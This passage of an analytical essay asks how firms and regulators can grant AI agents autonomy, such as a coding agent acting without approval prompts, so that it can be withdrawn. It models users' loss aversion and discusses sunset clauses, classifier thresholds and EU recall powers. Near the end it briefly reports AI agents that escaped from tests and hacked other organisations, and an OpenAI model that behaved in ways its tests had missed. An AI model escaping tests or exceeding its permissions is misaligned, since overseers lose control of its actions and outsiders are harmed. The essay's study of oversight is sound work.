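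Each developer with the permission would then name the smallest payment she would accept to work with approval prompts for another week. A computer would draw a price at random. If the price was at least as high as her figure, she would receive that price and lose the permission. Otherwise, she would keep the permission. She does best to name her true minimum, because her figure affects only whether she sells, not how much she gets. Any other figure could lead her to sell for too little or miss a price she would have accepted.

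Half of the developers without the permission would bid in the same way to buy it for a week. *PRISM-X* (2026) used this method to measure what people would pay for a week's subscription to an AI assistant, and *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used it for single tasks. The other half, like the choosers in the mug experiments, would choose between the permission and various sums of cash.

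The rival explanations have to stay constant across the groups:

- Skill: everyone works one day a week with approval on and passes the same reviewing test before naming a price.
- Switching cost: the researchers keep everyone's tools working in both modes, so that changing over takes one click.
- Knowledge of the benefit: everyone sees the same measured figure for the hours saved, and those without the permission try it for a day.
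- Reactance: selling is voluntary. In a separate group, a manager simply ends the permission, which shows how much being ordered adds.
- Competition: developers are paid individually, and nobody ranks them against colleagues.

The weekly day with approval could remind developers of the old way of working and stop their reference point from moving. An extra group without that day would show how much difference it makes.

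If an hour is worth $50 and the agent saves 5 hours a week, choosers should value the permission at about $250. If the loss is simply real, developers who have the permission should also ask for $250, however long they have had it. With λ = 2 and the adaptation rate from the coding-agent example, they should ask for about $264 after a week, $372 after three months and $483 after a year. If people become fully attached at once, as the mug experiments suggest, all three groups should ask for about $500. With λ = 1.3, which some researchers prefer, and the same adaptation rate, the figure after a year would be only $320, so the study would need enough people to detect a modest difference.

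A study with only owners and buyers, and no choosers, would greatly exaggerate how attached people had become to the permission. With λ = 2, buyers who feel the payment itself as a loss would offer only $125. The owners' $483 is nearly 4 times that, but about 1.9 times the choosers' $250.

People who love the permission might refuse to take part if they could lose it, as happened to METR. The researchers should therefore get everyone's agreement before assigning the groups, and treat any later refusal to name a price as a very high price. The experiment would still measure only what individual developers want. To learn what firms would do, researchers would have to ask similar questions of managers responsible for both the budget and the risk.

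### Why the answer matters

A firm can easily correct a bias. If developers ask for $483 to give up something worth $250, their manager can ask whether the firm would grant the permission today, knowing what it now knows, or can follow a rule set before anyone was attached to the permission. If they ask for $250 because going back would add five hours of work, neither method will help. The firm has to find a substitute that saves some of those hours, or accept the loss and compensate the people who bear it.

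Either mistake could be dangerous. A manager who dismisses a real loss as bias may require approval again without giving anyone time to review, and end up with reviewers who approve everything unread. The opposite mistake, treating bias as a real loss, may lead the manager to keep a permission that the firm would be better off without.

Compensation can also overcome the uncertainty that Fernandez and Rodrik describe. In the firm of 100 people, the winners gain 120 hours a week and the losers lose 80. Suppose the firm promises beforehand to make up the time anyone loses, for instance by cutting their workload. Each developer now expects to gain 0.67 hours a week instead of losing 0.67, and the firm still gains 40 hours a week overall.

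## Does the resistance last once the AI is gone?

People adapt to losses as well as gains, so any resistance that comes from a shifted reference point should fade after a withdrawal. A developer who has to approve every step again may resent it in the first week, but a year later she may see it as an ordinary part of the job.

In the coding-agent example, the team's reference point is 4.66 hours after a year. Suppose the firm then restores approval, and the reference point falls by 20% a month, the same rate as it rose. With λ = 2, the formula g + (λ − 1)r gives the safety benefit the team would need to accept approval willingly.

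| Months since withdrawal | Reference point r | Safety benefit needed (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.66 | 9.66 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 7.38 |
| 6 | 1.22 | 6.22 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 5.32 |

The bias almost disappears within a year, but the required safety benefit never drops below 5 hours a week because the team still loses that much work. A manager planning for three years could average the hours added by the bias over the whole period. They come to about 0.65 a week, so she should require a safety benefit of about 5.65 hours a week rather than 9.66.

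The falling rate is an assumption, and people don't always adapt to losses, as the Russian émigrés and the people living beside the new highway showed.

### People overestimate how bad a loss will feel

According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), people are good at predicting whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but they overestimate how strong the feelings will be. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call this the impact bias and report that people also overestimate how long the feelings will last.

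People also tend to underestimate how attached they will become to something new, so a firm could grant a permission too readily. It could later be too afraid to take the permission back because of the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how bad a loss will feel and for how long.

Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) tested whether the same mistake explains loss aversion in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*. Their first experiment had 54 participants. Some played a guessing game with $5 from the experimenters and finished either $4 up or $4 down. Others watched the computer play and predicted how they would have felt. The watchers expected a loss to hurt more than a gain would please. Among the players, winners were no happier than losers over the next two minutes.

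In the second experiment, 51 students received $5 and then either won another $5 or lost $3 on a coin toss. They had predicted that losing $3 would affect them more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. The winners felt about as good as they had expected, but the losers felt better than expected at both times. Most losers had expected to dwell on their disappointment. Afterwards they mostly thought about the $2 they had gained overall, although only 12 losers answered that question.

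These losses were tiny and came with an easy consolation, and ten minutes is a short time. A developer who loses five hours a week, by contrast, is reminded of it every working day. Kermer and colleagues accept that some losses may really hurt more than equal gains please, but they expect people to overestimate the pain even then.

*Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* found a similar pattern with larger sums. It surveyed investors who were customers of a large British bank between 2008 and 2010, when their portfolios often rose and fell. They were twice as sensitive to expected losses as to expected gains, but the effect shrank by more than half when they rated returns they had already experienced. If the extra weight on losses fell by half, λ would drop from 2 to 1.5, and the coding team's threshold after a year from 9.66 hours to 7.33.

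People decide whether to accept a withdrawal before they know what it is like, so an exaggerated forecast of how bad it will be can still stop it. If it goes ahead, it may be milder than they feared, but they may not learn much from this for next time. Kermer and colleagues think people might learn if they had several losses of the same kind in a short period, but few firms withdraw AI permissions that often.

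### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested whether people value a service differently after going without it. They randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported somewhat greater wellbeing.

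After four weeks without Facebook, participants continued to use it less than the comparison group did. They would also have needed less money to give it up again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that standard measures may overstate how much users benefit from Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures for AI could also overstate its benefits, since their respondents had not first spent a month without it.

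The users may have valued Facebook less after the break because they had got used to life without it, which shifted their reference point. They may also have broken a habit, or found that they were better off without Facebook. A developer who loses an agent is less likely to find that she is better off, since she has more work to do. The Facebook users had also agreed to the break and knew when it would end.

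The proposed experiment with 800 developers could include a similar test. Researchers would ask the developers who gave up the permission to name a second price after a month of approving each step. A lower price would show that some of their attachment had faded, provided the agent was still saving as much time for those who had kept the permission.

### How Stockholm came to accept a charge it had opposed

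In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into or out of the inner city, at first as a trial. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys taken before and after the charges began. Among people who weren't undecided, support fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% in 2005, just before the trial. It rose to 53% after four months of charges, 65% in 2007 and 68% in 2011.

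People's beliefs about the charge's benefits changed too little to explain the rise in support. Traffic across the boundary did fall by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%, but support more than tripled even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion. Among drivers who paid it often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

Many people also seem to have forgotten that they were once less favourable. In 2006, 29% of those surveyed were supporters who said they had become more positive that year. In a 2007 survey, only 13% said the same about 2006. An employee who once fought an approval rule might likewise come to believe she had never minded it.

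*Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) concluded that status quo bias was the main reason for a similar change in Gothenburg, and that none of the change came from benefits being larger than people had expected. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) reached much the same conclusion from four cities. Status quo bias, which protects an existing permission, could therefore also protect an approval rule once the rule has been in place for a while.

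The timing of Stockholm's referendum fits this explanation less well. The city switched the charges off before the vote in September 2006, so free driving was the status quo again when 53% voted to bring the charges back. Voters may still have thought of the charge as normal, or may have liked the results of the trial.

The case also had political features that an approval rule would lack. Parties that had opposed the charge came to value it partly as a way of paying for roads, and newspapers became much more favourable. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* also reports that support declined slightly after Stockholm and Gothenburg revised their systems. Still, two-thirds of people opposed the charge just before it began, and within months a majority supported it, eventually including a majority of those who paid the most.

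### When companions changed or disappeared

The AI cases from 2023 involve companion apps, and researchers mostly followed users for only a few weeks. That February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning them. The chatbots began to suggest changing the subject when users made advances.

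*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts on Replika forums from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to about 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on all but one day until the data ended, nearly a month later.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. If those percentages refer to the same set of posts, they amount to about four posts before the change and 63 after. The increase is worrying, but it is weak evidence about the typical user.

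Nobody can tell how long the anger would have lasted, because on 24 March Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion, including the erotic role-play. Newer users did not get that choice. The argument about attachment would predict this difference, since the older users had lost the feature, while for newer users it was only a forgone gain. Luka also had a commercial reason, since many of the older users had paid for the feature.

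De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, they rated how much they would mourn it at 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. These are forecasts, so the impact bias may have inflated the Replika figure, though it could have inflated the figures for pets and brands too.

Soulmate users lost their companions when the app's developer shut it down later in 2023. Banks surveyed 58 of them in the days before and after the shutdown. Most experienced the loss as a death, literal or metaphorical. According to Scientific American, they knew the chatbot was not a person, but many were grieving deeply. Syracuse University iSchool reports that a few were only disappointed. Most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another service. There was no later survey to show how they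 felt after a few months.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a newer study, covers many more such endings. The researchers searched five Reddit forums for posts about losing an AI companion, whether through a company's decision or the user's own, and read about 800 closely. Users who thought the loss could be reversed often kept trying to repair the companion. One wrote of being "addicted" to repeated attempts that always ended in another loss. Those who thought the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship, accept that it was over and move on. Users who had ended the relationship themselves also seemed to find more closure.

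If hope of a return keeps people attached, as it may have done at the Pentagon, a company could prolong the resistance by hinting that it may reverse a withdrawal. But the evidence is tentative. The summary table in the Reddit study lists repeated repair attempts even for companions that users thought had gone for good. Attachment could also cause the hope, if people who can't let go persuade themselves that the loss is reversible. And someone who has moved on has little reason to post about it.

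### Adapting to a ban and getting round it

Weeks after its order to Replika, the same authority had ChatGPT blocked in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first analysis of the ban, published in 2023, covered more than 8,000 professional developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for bypassing internet blocks much more.

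The recovery may have come from many developers regaining access to ChatGPT rather than adapting to its loss. The size of the initial fall is also uncertain, because the two later studies of the ban conflict on whether output fell overall.

Complaints about approval prompts die down when a team gets used to them, but also when it starts approving everything unread or moves its work to a personal account. The prompts provide protection only in the first case. A firm therefore needs to measure what people do after a withdrawal as well as how they feel about it. In Italy, records of traffic through tools used to get around the block were more informative than a survey of developers' mood would have been.

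Zhao and colleagues blocked AI sites in participants' browsers, which made the restriction harder to get around. Their experiment is therefore better evidence than the Italian recovery of how people cope without AI, though it concerns social life more than work.

### How long would a decision maker have to hold out?

Resistance may well be strongest from the announcement of a withdrawal through the first weeks after it takes effect. Measured support for Stockholm's congestion charge was lowest just before the charge began, and people often expect a loss to feel worse than it does. If decision makers can hold out through that period, much of the opposition may fade.

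Companies have often backed down before this could happen. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and promised a day later to restore it, and Luka restored Replika's role-play after seven weeks. At the rate assumed for the coding agent, the reference point would fall by only about 30% in seven weeks and by half in just over three months. The true rate could be much higher, since students became attached to mugs within minutes and Facebook users valued the service less after four weeks without it.

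Resistance does not always decline steadily, as the #Keep4o campaign was busier the second time. A second announcement can restart the resistance, so a firm that reverses a withdrawal and later repeats it may face the worst of the resistance twice.

If a firm keeps a restriction until its staff stop complaining, their silence does not prove that the firm was right. Suppose the approval rule takes five hours of the team's time each week and provides a safety benefit worth only four. The team would be right to want the AI's autonomy back on the first day, and still right a year later, even if it had stopped asking. The harm from the rule can also grow, for instance if slower work drives customers away.

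A rival that still offers the withdrawn service can prevent adaptation, because users who switch never have to get used to being without it. One user in the Reddit study had moved a companion from OpenAI's GPT to an app called Kindroid. If the most attached users leave, the original provider will receive fewer complaints and may conclude that people have adapted, even though those users still face the same risk elsewhere.

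## How can autonomy be granted so that it can be taken back?

Once people are angry about losing an AI permission, a firm can do little except hold out or give in. It has more choices when it grants the permission, because it can still influence what users expect and what alternatives they will have if they lose it.

### Permissions that expire unless renewed

An expiring permission ends on a set date unless someone extends it. Users who expect it to end have less reason to treat it as normal, so their reference point may move less. Expiry also changes the firm's default, because human approval returns if nobody acts. The change in default may matter more than users' expectations, since the Hungarian unemployment data suggest that people get used to a benefit even when they know its end date.

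Legislatures have tried this with sunset clauses, which set an expiry date for a law or some of its provisions (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022). In a study of Israel's parliament described by Oxford Law Blogs (2017), most temporary laws expired, contrary to the common belief that legislators nearly always renew them. But some of those laws may have dealt with temporary problems, while an AI permission is usually just as useful when it expires as when it was granted.

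American legislatures seem to renew expiring laws and agencies more often. A Mercatus Center study found that several states kept most of the agencies and statutes they reviewed, though they changed many of them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

Jones and Quandt studied sunset laws in US states between 1963 and 2022. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, they found that these laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal requires an active decision, and that expiry dates otherwise become symbolic. The study was about efficient government rather than safety, and Quandt works for an institute that promotes the findings, as the Cicero Institute's *New Research* shows.

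Legislatures can also abolish the expiry rule. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* lists a state that in 1992 stopped closing its agencies automatically every six years. Its legislature now has to pass a bill to close an agency.

Frequent renewals can make each review less thorough. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments of its models' dangers from three months to six. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the shorter schedule had made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. Developers who approve nearly all of an agent's permission prompts would probably approve a monthly renewal form just as readily. Two six-hour reviews a year take the same total time as twelve one-hour reviews, but each leaves more time to read the agent's logs.

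### Grants announced as trials

Announcing a grant of autonomy as a trial is also meant to keep users from treating the autonomy as normal. The 800-developer experiment could test whether this works by adding a group that has the permission for a year but learns on the first day that it is a trial with a fixed end. If expectations set the reference point, these developers should ask for about $250 to give it up a week early. If habit sets it, they should ask for about $483, like the other developers who had it for a year (assuming λ = 2).

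There is some reason to expect attachment anyway, since the people in Wolf and colleagues' experiments grew attached to objects they didn't own.

Trials can also make it easier to grant permissions that a firm would otherwise refuse. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, notes in a comparison of several countries that governments use sunset and review clauses to get controversial bills approved. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with such clauses are more likely to pass. A firm that approved ten trials without much thought could end up with more AI autonomy than if it had to defend each grant as permanent. The legal scholar Gersen sees a similar political danger in temporary laws, but still thinks they should be the rule in some areas.

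A limited release is easier to pause. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had behaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. Only a limited group inside the company was using the model, and their use was monitored. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Since the staff got the model back, we don't know how they would have reacted to losing it for good.

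A trial is more convincing if it stops before anyone decides what comes next, as Stockholm's did. Suppose the coding team has the permission for three months and then works with approval prompts for a month. At the 20% monthly rate, that month would lower the required safety benefit only from 7.44 to 6.95 hours a week, so it would do little to reduce attachment. But it would show whether the old way of working still functions, and the developers would then have to ask for autonomy again instead of the security department having to take it away.

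### Opt-in instead of default autonomy

Fewer users will get used to autonomy if they have to switch it on themselves. The electricity trial by Fowlie and colleagues suggests that the difference could be large.

People who opt in will tend to value autonomy most, so fewer people may oppose a later withdrawal, but they may be more determined. Opt-in can also make people less safe. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so a developer who approves every prompt may have less protection than one who uses auto mode. A firm could make the classifier the default and require opt-in only for irreversible actions, such as changes to a live database.

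### Notice and a tested substitute

Early notice can soften the feeling of loss, and it gives people time to adapt their tools. A good substitute reduces the loss itself. Software engineers already have conventions for withdrawing an interface. Wu describes research recommending that developers first mark it as due for removal, warn its users in good time and tell them what to use instead.

Advance notice of a withdrawal also gives opponents a date to organise against, as OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o's retirement did. But keeping a withdrawal secret is a poor way to avoid opposition. Users also protested when OpenAI removed the model without notice, and that time they got it back. Longer notice might not have satisfied many people either, since only 6.7% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about how OpenAI managed the transition, which includes the notice period.

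How much notice a firm should give before withdrawing autonomy depends on the danger of leaving it in place. Suppose the coding team needs 100 hours to rebuild its scripts with four weeks' notice, and 160 hours if the approval requirement returns overnight. Notice saves 60 hours of rebuilding, and the agent saves another 20 hours during those four weeks. Waiting is worthwhile only if the expected loss from the danger is less than 80 hours over the four weeks, or 20 hours a week. If the firm expects to lose 7 hours a week, it should give notice, but if an accident has raised the estimate to 53, it should restore approval at once.

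In an emergency, people get no time to prepare. The firm can avoid much of this problem if, when it grants the permission, it warns users that it may suspend the permission at any time for safety reasons and shows them the mode they would fall back to. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, users who believe the warning will feel a smaller loss. A general warning also gives opponents no date to campaign against. But users may not believe it. Most online services reserve the right to change or end a feature, and few users expect them to do so.

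The firm can also suspend the permission first and hear objections afterwards. It might give the developers two weeks to show that the danger was exaggerated. But people who hope to get the permission back can stay attached to it, so the firm should say what evidence would restore it and when it will decide.

### Keeping staff able to work unaided

Staff who can still do the work themselves lose less when the agent's autonomy ends, and they are better at checking its work. Maintaining their skills reduces the real losses from withdrawal but does little about bias.

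In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, after an analysis found more errors in manual flying. A software firm could similarly set aside some tasks for people to do without the agent, especially people who joined after it arrived. This takes time every week, and managers will be tempted to drop it when a deadline is close.

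### Practice runs without the AI

In a practice run, the whole team works without the AI's autonomy for a day. This helps a manager see how large the loss is and whether forecasts of it are exaggerated. Repeated practice runs may also make the forecasts more accurate, because Kermer and colleagues think people could learn from repeated, similar losses. If the agent saves five hours in a five-day week, a team that holds one practice day a month loses about 12 of the 260 hours the agent would save in a year.

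But people may avoid the test, as METR's developers did when they held back tasks. If a team saves its hard jobs for the day after a practice run, it learns only that it can do easy ones. The firm could prevent this by choosing the day at random. Netflix has long used a program that shuts down some of its servers at random, so that its engineers build services that can survive a failure.

### Conditions for withdrawal fixed in advance

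A firm can also decide in advance what would make it withdraw a permission. It then weighs the danger against the convenience before anyone is attached to the convenience. This affects the last step of the argument, in which people's displeasure at losing a permission influences the decision to withdraw it.

For the coding agent, the firm could run a monthly test that includes 200 dangerous commands. A classifier that blocks 89% of them would stop about 178, so the firm could commit to restoring approval if the classifier ever stopped fewer than 165. A classifier that still blocked 89% would fall below that threshold by chance in well under 1% of tests, while one that had declined to 75% would fall below it in about 99%. The rule would not help with a danger that the test commands didn't represent, so someone would still need the authority to act on their own judgement.

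AI companies' own conditions are much less precise. The EU's voluntary code of practice for advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes closest to a general rule. Signatories agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks are no longer acceptable. They must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would fail, and update their safety report if one of these occurs or there is a serious incident or near miss.

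But each company largely decides for itself what counts as acceptable. It gives its list of conditions to the EU's AI Office but doesn't have to publish the full list, and conditions that users have never seen can't change what they expect.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting such conditions. Its section on incidents describes teams that investigate and contain them, but does not specify when OpenAI would withdraw a model.

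Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has become less binding. In 2023 the company promised to stop supplying a deployed model to new customers if the model proved more capable than tests had shown. Under the May 2025 version, it could deploy a model that had crossed a danger threshold only with the required safeguards in place. The 2026 version sets no condition under which Anthropic must withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic promises to delay deployment in a few situations, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". It will also publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

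Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. That may be true, but the change makes the promise weakest when rivals continue developing, which is also when a company would be most tempted to keep a dangerous model.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, as its models approached the framework's critical thresholds. Most of the document dates from 2023, so there are good reasons to update it. But a company with a valuable model near a threshold also has more to lose by keeping the threshold where it is. It would be safer for an outside body to approve any change that loosened a condition.

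### Who can order a withdrawal today

A developer or an administrator can restore approval prompts in Claude Code, and Anthropic can remove a mode or a model for everyone. Some regulators can stop a particular product, as California did with Cruise's robotaxis. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million.

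*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company first. If the company offers measures to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This procedure resembles the talks between Tesla and NHTSA more than the immediate suspension of Cruise's permits.

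The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model so far. Its spokesman said on 11 September that it could do so "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. It was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, but might open formal investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

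Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape during testing, and Stanciuc points out that the law exempts research. A market restriction would also be a poor fit for these incidents because they happened in the companies' own tests. European customers could lose the models while the companies kept testing them.

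### Users' claims to continuity

Making withdrawal easy also gives more power to whoever can order it. A company could cite safety when it wanted to drop a model because it was expensive to run. Even honest caution can be excessive. If a firm suspended the coding agent's autonomy for four weeks ten times a year, the team would lose 200 of the 260 hours the agent saves each year.

People who have paid for a service and built their work around it can reasonably expect some protection from this. Their claim doesn't depend on loss aversion or affection for a chatbot. In Wu's study, 34% of the posts that defended GPT-4o by appealing to users' rights gave no other reason, the highest share for any major category.

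Some losses were also avoidable. Wu reports that on 17 February 2026 OpenAI removed the API version of GPT-4o that it had updated to match the one in ChatGPT, and that it never released an unchanging copy of that version. Programmers who had relied on it could use only an older version, from November 2024.

In most cases a company can meet these claims with an explanation, time to prepare, a refund for any unused service and a way to export data. In an emergency it may have to provide these after the withdrawal. Users can't reasonably claim a right to keep a dangerous model, particularly if other people would bear the harm. If users can export their data, they may use it to recreate the withdrawn system elsewhere, as some of GPT-4o's users did.

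### The coding agent

The firm in the opening example could start by letting the team's agent act alone only in a copy of the firm's software that holds no customer data. The permission would last six months, and the security department would decide whether to renew it. The team would have one practice day a month, chosen at random, and everyone would know the rule about the 165 blocked commands. If the permission expired or the firm suspended it, the agent would ask only before its riskiest actions.

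That fallback could do more to keep the permission revocable than the expiry date. Suppose it preserves 4 of the 5 hours that the agent saves each week. After a year the team's reference point is 4.66 hours, so keeping full autonomy is worth 5 − 4.66 = 0.34. With λ = 2, the fallback is worth 2 × (4 − 4.66) = −1.32. The team would therefore accept it for a safety benefit of

0.34 + 1.32 = 1.66 hours a week

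compared with 9.66 for a return to approving everything. By contrast, if the firm relied only on an expiry date and the team thought renewal was as likely as not, it would still want 7.5 hours before returning to full approval.

The fallback also has to remove enough of the danger. If a flaw wastes 7 hours a week and asking before risky actions prevents only a fifth of that, asking saves 1.4 hours. An unbiased team would accept the change, because the team would lose only one hour by it, but the loss-averse team would not. The security department would then have to impose the change or find a better fallback.

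The firm should also wait before counting on the saved hours in its budget. If it cuts two jobs in the first month, the permission can still expire on schedule, but the firm may no longer have enough people to review what the agent does.
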